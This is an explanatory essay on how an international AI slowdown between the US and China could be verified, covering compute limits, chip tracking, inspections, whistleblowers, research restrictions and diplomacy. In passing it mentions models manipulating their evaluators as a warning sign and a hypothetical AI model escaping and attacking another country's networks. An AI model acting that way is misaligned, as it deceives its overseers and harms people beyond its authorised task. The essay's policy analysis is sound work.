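A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 99 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run of that size. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, they would have to verify only about 4 per cent. If a developer could spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over a year, inspectors would have to verify about 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule it out.

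Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and describe several ways to check such a record:

- **Re-running:** inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on separate computers and see whether they get the same results.
- **Network taps:** devices intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
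- **Sensors:** power meters and similar instruments help inspectors estimate how much work the site did in total.
- **On-chip features:** security functions built into each chip log what it has run.

All four have unsolved problems. Re-running requires a small data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same model can give slightly different results on two runs, so inspectors have to tell harmless variation from a false record. On-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each side would have to trust chips that the other may have designed, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.

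Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. Text takes up only a few bytes per word, so the slow connection could carry a model's answers to customers. It would hold up training across groups, because chips training a model together exchange far more data, possibly trillions of bytes at a time for a model as large as Kimi K3. Engineers could probably set up these connections with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

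Inspections would work much better with a high limit on training compute than a low one. A single group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors enforcing the draft agreement would need to monitor smaller groups or use additional checks. The same group would need more than 60 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes compute accounting for companies that have agreed to slow down. Each company would log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job, and publish the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and most of the chips serve customers instead. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not hold up if companies were under pressure to cheat, but argue that more thorough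 auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

An error of that size would hardly matter when confirming a fall from 66 to 20 per cent. But it would be far too large for enforcing a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, because 6 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s could complete one in five days. Slowing AI development by limiting its share of compute may therefore be easier to verify than a strict ban on training.

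### The risk that inspectors learn too much

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, identifies a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who can see exactly what a chip is doing may also see a company's training methods, its customers' data or a government's military work. If they can copy a frontier model's weights, they can obtain the product of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement risks leaking sensitive information.

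Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal only whether a site has obeyed the rules. One proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared and report only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine a rival's model and report only its conclusions. This would make secrets much easier to protect, but both governments would first have to be convinced that nobody had tampered with the inspecting system.

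Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a verification device that the other built alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The researchers stress that the available methods vary in maturity and still need testing.

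Monitoring equipment that can stop a chip that breaks the rules may also let whoever operates it shut down another country's data centres for other reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder but also slow a justified response.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that one of the most common objections to a 2026 plan for the United States and China to track all AI chips was that it would create a surveillance state, with critics calling the plan "Orwellian" and a "global panopticon". Those descriptions are exaggerated for a rule that applies only from half a million dollars' worth of specialised chips. But the objection would become stronger if algorithmic progress forced governments to lower the limit to one or two chips.

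### Methods that governments could use now

| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory counts, inspectors and cameras | Yes | Governments have to let foreign inspectors in |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Timed messages to locate chips | Nearly; CSET recommends a trial period | Imprecise, and less reliable against a state |
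| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably soon | Small groups can still do small runs |
| Network taps and sensors | No | Unsolved technical problems |
| Re-running work in a trusted data centre | No | Both sides have to trust the data centre |
| On-chip logs | No, beyond basic security features | Owners may have to replace existing chips |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other technical methods would take years. A small group of engineers was still working on the technology in August 2026, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). Since so few people are working on it, the delay may be due more to a lack of funding than to the difficulty of the task.

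*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), a review by a writer who disclaims any expertise, concluded that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could then check that they stayed shut. *Article VII*, a draft treaty clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that until remote monitoring is secure, inspectors would probably have to watch the chips continuously on site or the owners would have to switch them off.

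A shutdown is much easier to verify than a promise not to train, because a chip without power can't train a model. It would also be extremely expensive, because customers would lose access to existing models. Governments could reduce the expense by keeping a few closely watched data centres open and using the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Better monitoring tools would allow more data centres to reopen.

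### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can learn nothing from a register about chips that a government has left off it. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that finding one hidden data centre would prove that a country has cheated, but no number of clean inspections can show that it has hidden nothing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they require. A state can use some of them, such as satellite imaging, without anyone's permission. Others need access for inspectors or an agreement about chip design. None is foolproof by itself, so a state would have to combine several.

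Power use and heat are good clues to very large sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. It would need a large grid connection or its own power plant, and equipment to remove the heat. Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home, and no satellite could pick them out.

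Horinger shows what analysts can learn from commercial satellite images, but Huawei was not hiding the site. A government building a secret one would take more care, which is presumably why Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Purchase records may be more useful. A large site needs transformers, cooling equipment and networking hardware as well as chips, and each supplier has records and employees who might wonder where the equipment went.

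Inspectors could learn of a forbidden training run from informants, which requires no new technology. If 200 people knew about a covert project and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. These figures are optimistic for a state project, because the state would choose people it trusted and could punish anyone who talked. Whistleblower programmes would need to offer informants, and probably their families, protection abroad.

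Inspectors would be more likely to detect a forbidden training run if they combined methods. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had an even chance of detecting a covert project, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one would detect it. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone deciding to talk. The other three layers are technical and are not ready.

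When several clues point to the same building, the draft agreement would let inspectors demand to see it. A government might refuse even if it had no forbidden chips there, for example because the building had a military purpose. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors can already do this. The other parties then don't have to prove what was inside, although they still have to decide how severely to respond.

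### How much compute could a covert project divert?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a deal called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to track AI chips, make AI research public and develop AI slowly, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its median estimate is that a covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute.

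They reach such a low figure mainly because both governments would know where almost all the chips were. A covert project would have to divert its chips before inspectors counted them. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the total, or about 0.5 per cent of the amount used for AI research and development.

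The Plan A estimate is an expert judgement about a system that does not exist, and the record of smuggling suggests it may be too hopeful. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. If a third of that is smuggled, smugglers got roughly 3 per cent of the world total past American export controls, six times the share in the estimate. The comparison is harsh, because Plan A would bring far stricter inspections than those controls had. But the first count of chips under any agreement would have to include those sold during the years of weak enforcement.

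Half a per cent is still 500,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of their peak, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half, and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about eight weeks. They would be hard to hide for long, because they would draw about 700 megawatts as H100s, and more than 200 even if the chips were three times as efficient. In the scenario, inspectors eventually become confident that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors and ways to check chips without revealing secrets, neither of which would be available for an agreement made now.

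Whether a project of this size would be a disaster depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, companies in many countries continue to develop AI openly, with about 200 times as much compute for research as the covert project has, so Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the covert project to progress much more slowly than the open ones. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the honest countries would not be training better models, so the covert project could overtake them. A complete moratorium would therefore need to keep covert projects much smaller than Plan A would need to, or find them much sooner.

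## Could limits on research be checked?

Even if inspectors found every large group of AI chips, researchers could learn to do more with the chips that remained legal. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would fit under the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 months at the highest rate and six years at the lowest. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well as chips.

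Research is much harder to monitor than a large data centre. It includes work on better training data, which can improve a model without extra chips.

### How many chips does a discovery take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing each took to develop. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher cites this finding and adds that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

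The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from experiments on one machine. Its eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100, and the experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, enough to repeat all of the experiments in under two hours.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed the computing they used on ideas that failed. Experiments are also getting bigger. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then hinder research more than it would have in the past. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably use them more carefully.

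There is also evidence that small experiments produce small gains. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. The combined gain from everything they tested was less than a factor of 10.

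Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute of the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and about 1/29 to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, since their largest model had fewer than 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their supply of compute kept growing. Under a cap, they might look for methods suited to small runs.

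Both findings can be true, because the transformer took little compute to discover but was most valuable at large scale. A hidden group with a few dozen chips might have a good idea, but it would struggle to build a frontier model or confirm that the idea works in one. Either would require a large cluster, which inspectors are much more likely to find.

### Defining forbidden research

Inspectors can't recognise forbidden research until someone has defined it, whereas they can count chips without understanding what the chips do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and better ways to design and make AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis could continue if it did not make AI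 more capable in general. That boundary is blurry, because a better training method that a medical team develops for its own model may also help everyone else who trains models.

Under a more practical rule in the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Comparing code with a list is much easier for an inspector than judging whether a new idea is dangerous.

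Governments would still disagree about what to put on the list. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job, and people argue over whether to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The draft agreement does have one, but either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions, so the two could easily deadlock.

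### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher, who also helped write the draft agreement, leaves open which research to forbid and asks how governments could check that it had stopped. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as public warnings from national leaders, would discourage cheating rather than detect it.

| Group | Mechanisms | Scher's top choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
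| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Inspectors must be sure they have all the code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Does not cover hidden chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably measure the limit of a model's abilities |

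Scher proposes rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer anonymous channels and asylum for informants' families. Rewards would probably work better against companies than against states, which may treat an informant as a traitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

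Interviewers may also catch people who don't intend to inform on anyone. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would expose a state project in front of that state's officials. Neutral ground and guarantees of safety, which Scher and Thiergart recommend, seem essential. Even then, inspectors should be careful about treating silence as evidence of guilt. Before the 2003 war, Iraqi scientists generally refused to speak to United Nations weapons inspectors without an Iraqi official present. American officials took this as a sign of guilt, but Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

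The number of people to interview is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and so suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

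At companies that openly work on AI, Scher proposes having an AI system read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell human inspectors only about possible breaches. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Full-time auditors could help, much like the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. A determined company could find five people willing to lie, but any of them might later become a whistleblower.

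Many discoveries are useful only at large scale. If inspectors reviewed the code of every training run on monitored chips, a hidden group would risk exposing its new method by using it on a large declared cluster. This check is probably the best way to deal with small secret experiments, though it would not stop a state that had also hidden a large cluster.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban even without inspections. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years at 10 per cent would bring one ordinary year's progress. Actual progress could well be greater, because rival companies now duplicate much of one another's work. A government with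 a covert project could also keep its best researchers working full-time, even if most people elsewhere had stopped.

### What chemical weapons inspectors found

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty's text, as published by FAS, requires at least 12 hours' notice of the site before inspectors reach the country. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. No state has ever requested such an inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations during the treaty's first five years in force. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

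Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have achieved a great deal. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* reports that the treaty has 193 members and that they finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013, had not declared everything. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, says that by October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and inspectors still had 26 unresolved issues.

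The inspectors knew that the declaration was incomplete, but they made much faster progress after the Assad government fell that December. The treaty's inspectorate, OPCW (2026), reports that since March 2025 it has visited 20 locations, interviewed weapons experts and received more than 50,000 pages of documents from the new authorities. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May OPCW teams found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Finding them took more than 12 years from Syria's accession, which would be far too long in AI, where rivals are months apart. Evidence of AI research would also be easier to destroy, since a laboratory can delete its code in minutes, while chemical weapons leave behind residues and old bombs.

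The draft AI agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours. But the council that approves them would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or inspectors would be unable to act on good intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself.

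### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments don't have to wait for better verification technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk through data centres, question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They might use AI systems to search the records for possible breaches.

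Companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether those jobs are meant to make models more capable. They could also enforce rules that can't be checked with satellites or a chip register, such as a limit on how long AI systems may work without supervision.

METR's experience shows how much harder inspection is with less access. A METR staff member writes in Planned Obsolescence that, for an earlier report on AI risks, evaluators had to prepare specific questions in advance and justify each one. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. Inspectors who could read everything could notice problems they had not thought to ask about.

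Choussat and Khoja argue that companies can't keep trade secrets from a foreign state anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. RAND agrees that training methods are harder to protect than a model's weights, because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, but does not consider the problem insoluble. An inspector who can read all of a company's code, including the experiments that failed, could also learn far more than a spy who steals part of a method. If the agreement collapsed, a company three months ahead could lose its lead.

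Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to Russian and American inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors could count a warhead under a cover without learning how to build one, whereas whole-lab inspectors would see exactly how to build a better model. Governments may decide that slowing down is worth revealing this knowledge, but the leading companies would lose the most.

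State secrecy is a bigger obstacle because the proposal covers companies. Barnett warns that a government which keeps inspectors out of a military data centre may also keep them out of classified research, and its rivals could not then confirm that no forbidden work was going on there. Visa problems can hold up even routine inspections. Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues* describes an earlier case in which China had not issued visas for ten American drug inspectors and seven food inspectors whom the US government had the money to send.

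Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden laboratories by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips that companies declare. This could expose a large project but would easily miss one with eight H100s. Whole-lab inspection could therefore verify a slowdown at known companies without new technology, if both governments accepted the loss of secrets, but it can't verify a complete ban on research.

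### How much would leak?

The team behind Plan A considered three levels of openness for a world in which AI research continues slowly. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives "very rough" guesses of the share of new algorithms that would leak. One of the plan's authors used these guesses to estimate how much of all progress would reach covert projects, and how much of the information needed for good safety decisions would reach the public. All the percentages below are personal judgements, not measurements.

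| Level of openness | Who sees the research | Algorithms leaked | Progress covert projects could use | Safety information reaching the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Almost everyone | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; others get edited reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Minimal | Researchers and auditors confined to secure sites | 14% | 7% | 0% |

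The 38 per cent figure assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, whose benefits are stored in a model's weights. With full openness, 67 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second would leak:

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%

To protect the weights under full openness, the plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about a megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about a month, even if the thieves could use the whole connection. Under filtered openness, most leaks would come from what researchers remember when they go home. Minimal openness would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off almost all communication, which few people would accept for long.

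The Plan A team prefers full openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Outside scientists could spot dangerous work and breaches of the rules, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep secret. The METR staff member in Planned Obsolescence likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so their confidence in the ranking should be modest.

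A complete moratorium would avoid much of this dilemma. Inspectors would not need to learn how large-scale research worked to check that it had stopped, and there would be few new discoveries to leak.

### Surveillance of researchers

Several of Scher's mechanisms would be very intrusive. Researchers might have monitoring software on their work computers, leave their phones outside secure offices, take lie-detector tests or become targets of sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

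Even an honest government would accuse innocent people. Suppose it screens 50,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the rules, with a test that catches 90 per cent of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag 18 rule-breakers and about 500 innocent people. Lie detectors may well be less accurate than this test, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

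Checks on research at American universities have already produced errors. Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) describes a congressional report, prepared with the help of AI, that named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or US government funding. Under a moratorium, a researcher wrongly suspected of forbidden AI work could lose a job or a visa before anyone corrected the mistake.

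Restrictions would also affect people who never broke a rule. Researchers might have to register their plans and submit papers for approval, and some would avoid permitted subjects that closely resembled forbidden ones. Free-speech law would limit what the US government could restrict. Secrecy rules can fail even after inconveniencing honest researchers for years. The United States treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, but people abroad had been using PGP, an American encryption program, since 1991.

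Governments could rely more on rewards. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to help other countries build bombs. Paying 5,000 leading AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion, about the price of the chips for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The money would not persuade every researcher, but offering it would respect their privacy.

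### When AI systems do the research

Governments could introduce whistleblowing and interviews sooner than other checks, but both work only if people know what is going on. If AI systems did most of the work and a covert project needed five people instead of 200, its yearly chance of exposure would fall from 87 per cent to about 5 per cent, assuming as before that each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year.

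AI systems are also easier to hide than people. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up about a trillion bytes and could fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Kimi K3 is nearly three times that size and would fit only if heavily compressed. Sixteen chips can run only a limited number of copies and small experiments, so anyone running a serious covert project would still want many more chips, but they would no longer need to recruit hundreds of experts.

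Automating AI research could make it easier to inspect, provided it runs on monitored chips. An AI system doing research leaves a record of its instructions, code and results, whereas nobody can read a human scientist's thoughts. Scher adds that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software could search the records for forbidden research, as companies already search for other kinds of misuse. But catching people who use ordinary AI services for such research would require scanning customers' conversations too, which would extend the privacy problem from thousands of researchers to everyone who uses AI.

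Scher therefore wants to prevent the development of AI that can automate AI research. He suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of research ability. This would give up one of AI's most valuable uses, and it may already be too late for some models, since AI is speeding up research at the leading companies. If governments ordered those companies to delete the models, compliance would be hard to check. Training leaves copies on many chips, and Barnett calls proving that every copy is gone "an unsolved problem".

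## Would the United States and China join, and how long would an agreement hold?

Inspectors can check American and Chinese data centres only if both governments let them in. By early December 2026 neither government had agreed to slow AI development, although their leaders had met three times that year and promised to discuss AI's risks. A pause would probably become harder to enforce each year, because both countries would keep adding chips that a violator could use.

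### What the two governments have agreed

China's foreign ministry has rejected the American executives' call to slow down, even though Chinese security officials have also warned about AI. A government can fear a technology and still distrust a proposal to slow it that comes from the leading companies. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May opinion piece in Townhall, gives an example of this distrust. Its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to develop nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

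President Xi has sounded more willing to cooperate on safety than President Trump. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But accepting a limit on training would go much further than saying that humans should control AI.

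| Meeting | What the leaders agreed about AI | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | A human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | All other uses of AI |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Regular talks on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | Any limit on development |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans must take part in major military decisions | How either side would check |

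China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats the Lima agreement as a modest starting point for cooperation. The Washington summit added working groups and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but says analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, for example, officials could use the incident channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Under a moratorium, they could also use it to ask about unexplained chips.

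The day after the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that under the Shenzhen agreement neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on guardrails, but gives too little detail to judge its importance.

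That same week, the United States was trying to slow China down. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued its toughest chip rule since Trump returned to office. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries where buyers might pass chips on, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. On 23 November the department also blacklisted Megaspeed, which had rented Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

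Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks both sides may prefer to start with something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

### The problem of second place

China has far less AI compute than the United States, so if both countries stopped where they are, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

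A naval treaty between the world wars supports this argument. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the tonnage that the United States and Britain each kept. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. A country may therefore accept second place for a while, especially if it could not win a race anyway, but it is likely to leave the agreement once it thinks it could do better.

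The United States has the opposite worry, that a pause lasting well into the 2030s might give China time to develop its own advanced lithography machines and bring its chip industry much closer to those of the United States and its allies. American negotiators would therefore want either a short pause or limits on chip production, but Chinese negotiators would see such limits as another way to keep China behind.

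Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to bring it into a mutual agreement. Chip exports and remote access to American chips are the most obvious things to restrict. Rhodium Group's scenarios help show how much such a threat might matter. They compare a permissive policy, which lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud companies, with a strict one, which cracks down on smuggling and renting and ends licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The figures are units of compute in the United States for each unit available to Chinese companies.

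| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

A move from permissive to strict policy would cut China's compute relative to the American total by about 40 per cent in 2027. In 2030 the cut would be about 70 per cent if Chinese factories struggled but only 40 per cent if they did well. The threat of a stricter policy is therefore serious, but Chinese leaders have less reason to give in to it if they are confident in their own chip industry. They are already trying to do without American chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, so threatening to stop those sales might not achieve much. Restricting smuggled and rented chips would hurt more, because they probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

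A threat also works only if the United States can lift the restrictions when China agrees. The president could offer to relax the November rule in return for inspections and limits on training, but he would lose that option if Congress wrote the restrictions into law. Rhodium Group expects American policy to be muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. A muddled policy would make both the threat and the offer harder to believe.

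Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the assumption that slowing American development would let China win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead. The American lead in compute gives the comparison some support. If Vagle is right, Washington could safely slow down first and use its restraint to open negotiations. But Chinese models are only months behind, so slowing down alone would be safe for months rather than years.

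### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Negotiators might find it easier to agree on what should trigger a pause than on a speed limit. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a list of warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluators, and unusual increases in chip use. Both countries would slow or stop certain kinds of development when the signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than the safeguards against it.

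This approach requires less of China at the start, since neither country has to stop until the danger is closer. It also avoids disputes over censorship, surveillance and other subjects the two governments will not agree on soon. But both would need to see the warning signs in each other's companies, which requires much the same inspections as a pause. Some signs are hard to measure. METR had good access to Anthropic and still could not say precisely how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. A government that did not want to stop could argue over the measurement until it was too late, so the agreement would have to specify in advance which people decide.

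Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. She previously chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are more cautious about transactions with those countries. A similar list for AI might make chipmakers and cloud companies wary of a country that refused inspections, but it would put far less pressure on China or the United States than on a small country.

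### Responding to a breach

| Response | What it could achieve | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resuming development | Keeps the cheat from gaining a long lead | Ends the pause |
| Sanctions on chips and trade | Makes expansion harder and cheating more expensive | Too slow if the cheat already has its chips; retaliation |
| Sabotage | Delays a particular project | Retaliation, or an attack on the wrong target |
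| Military strikes | Destroys a known data centre | War between nuclear powers |

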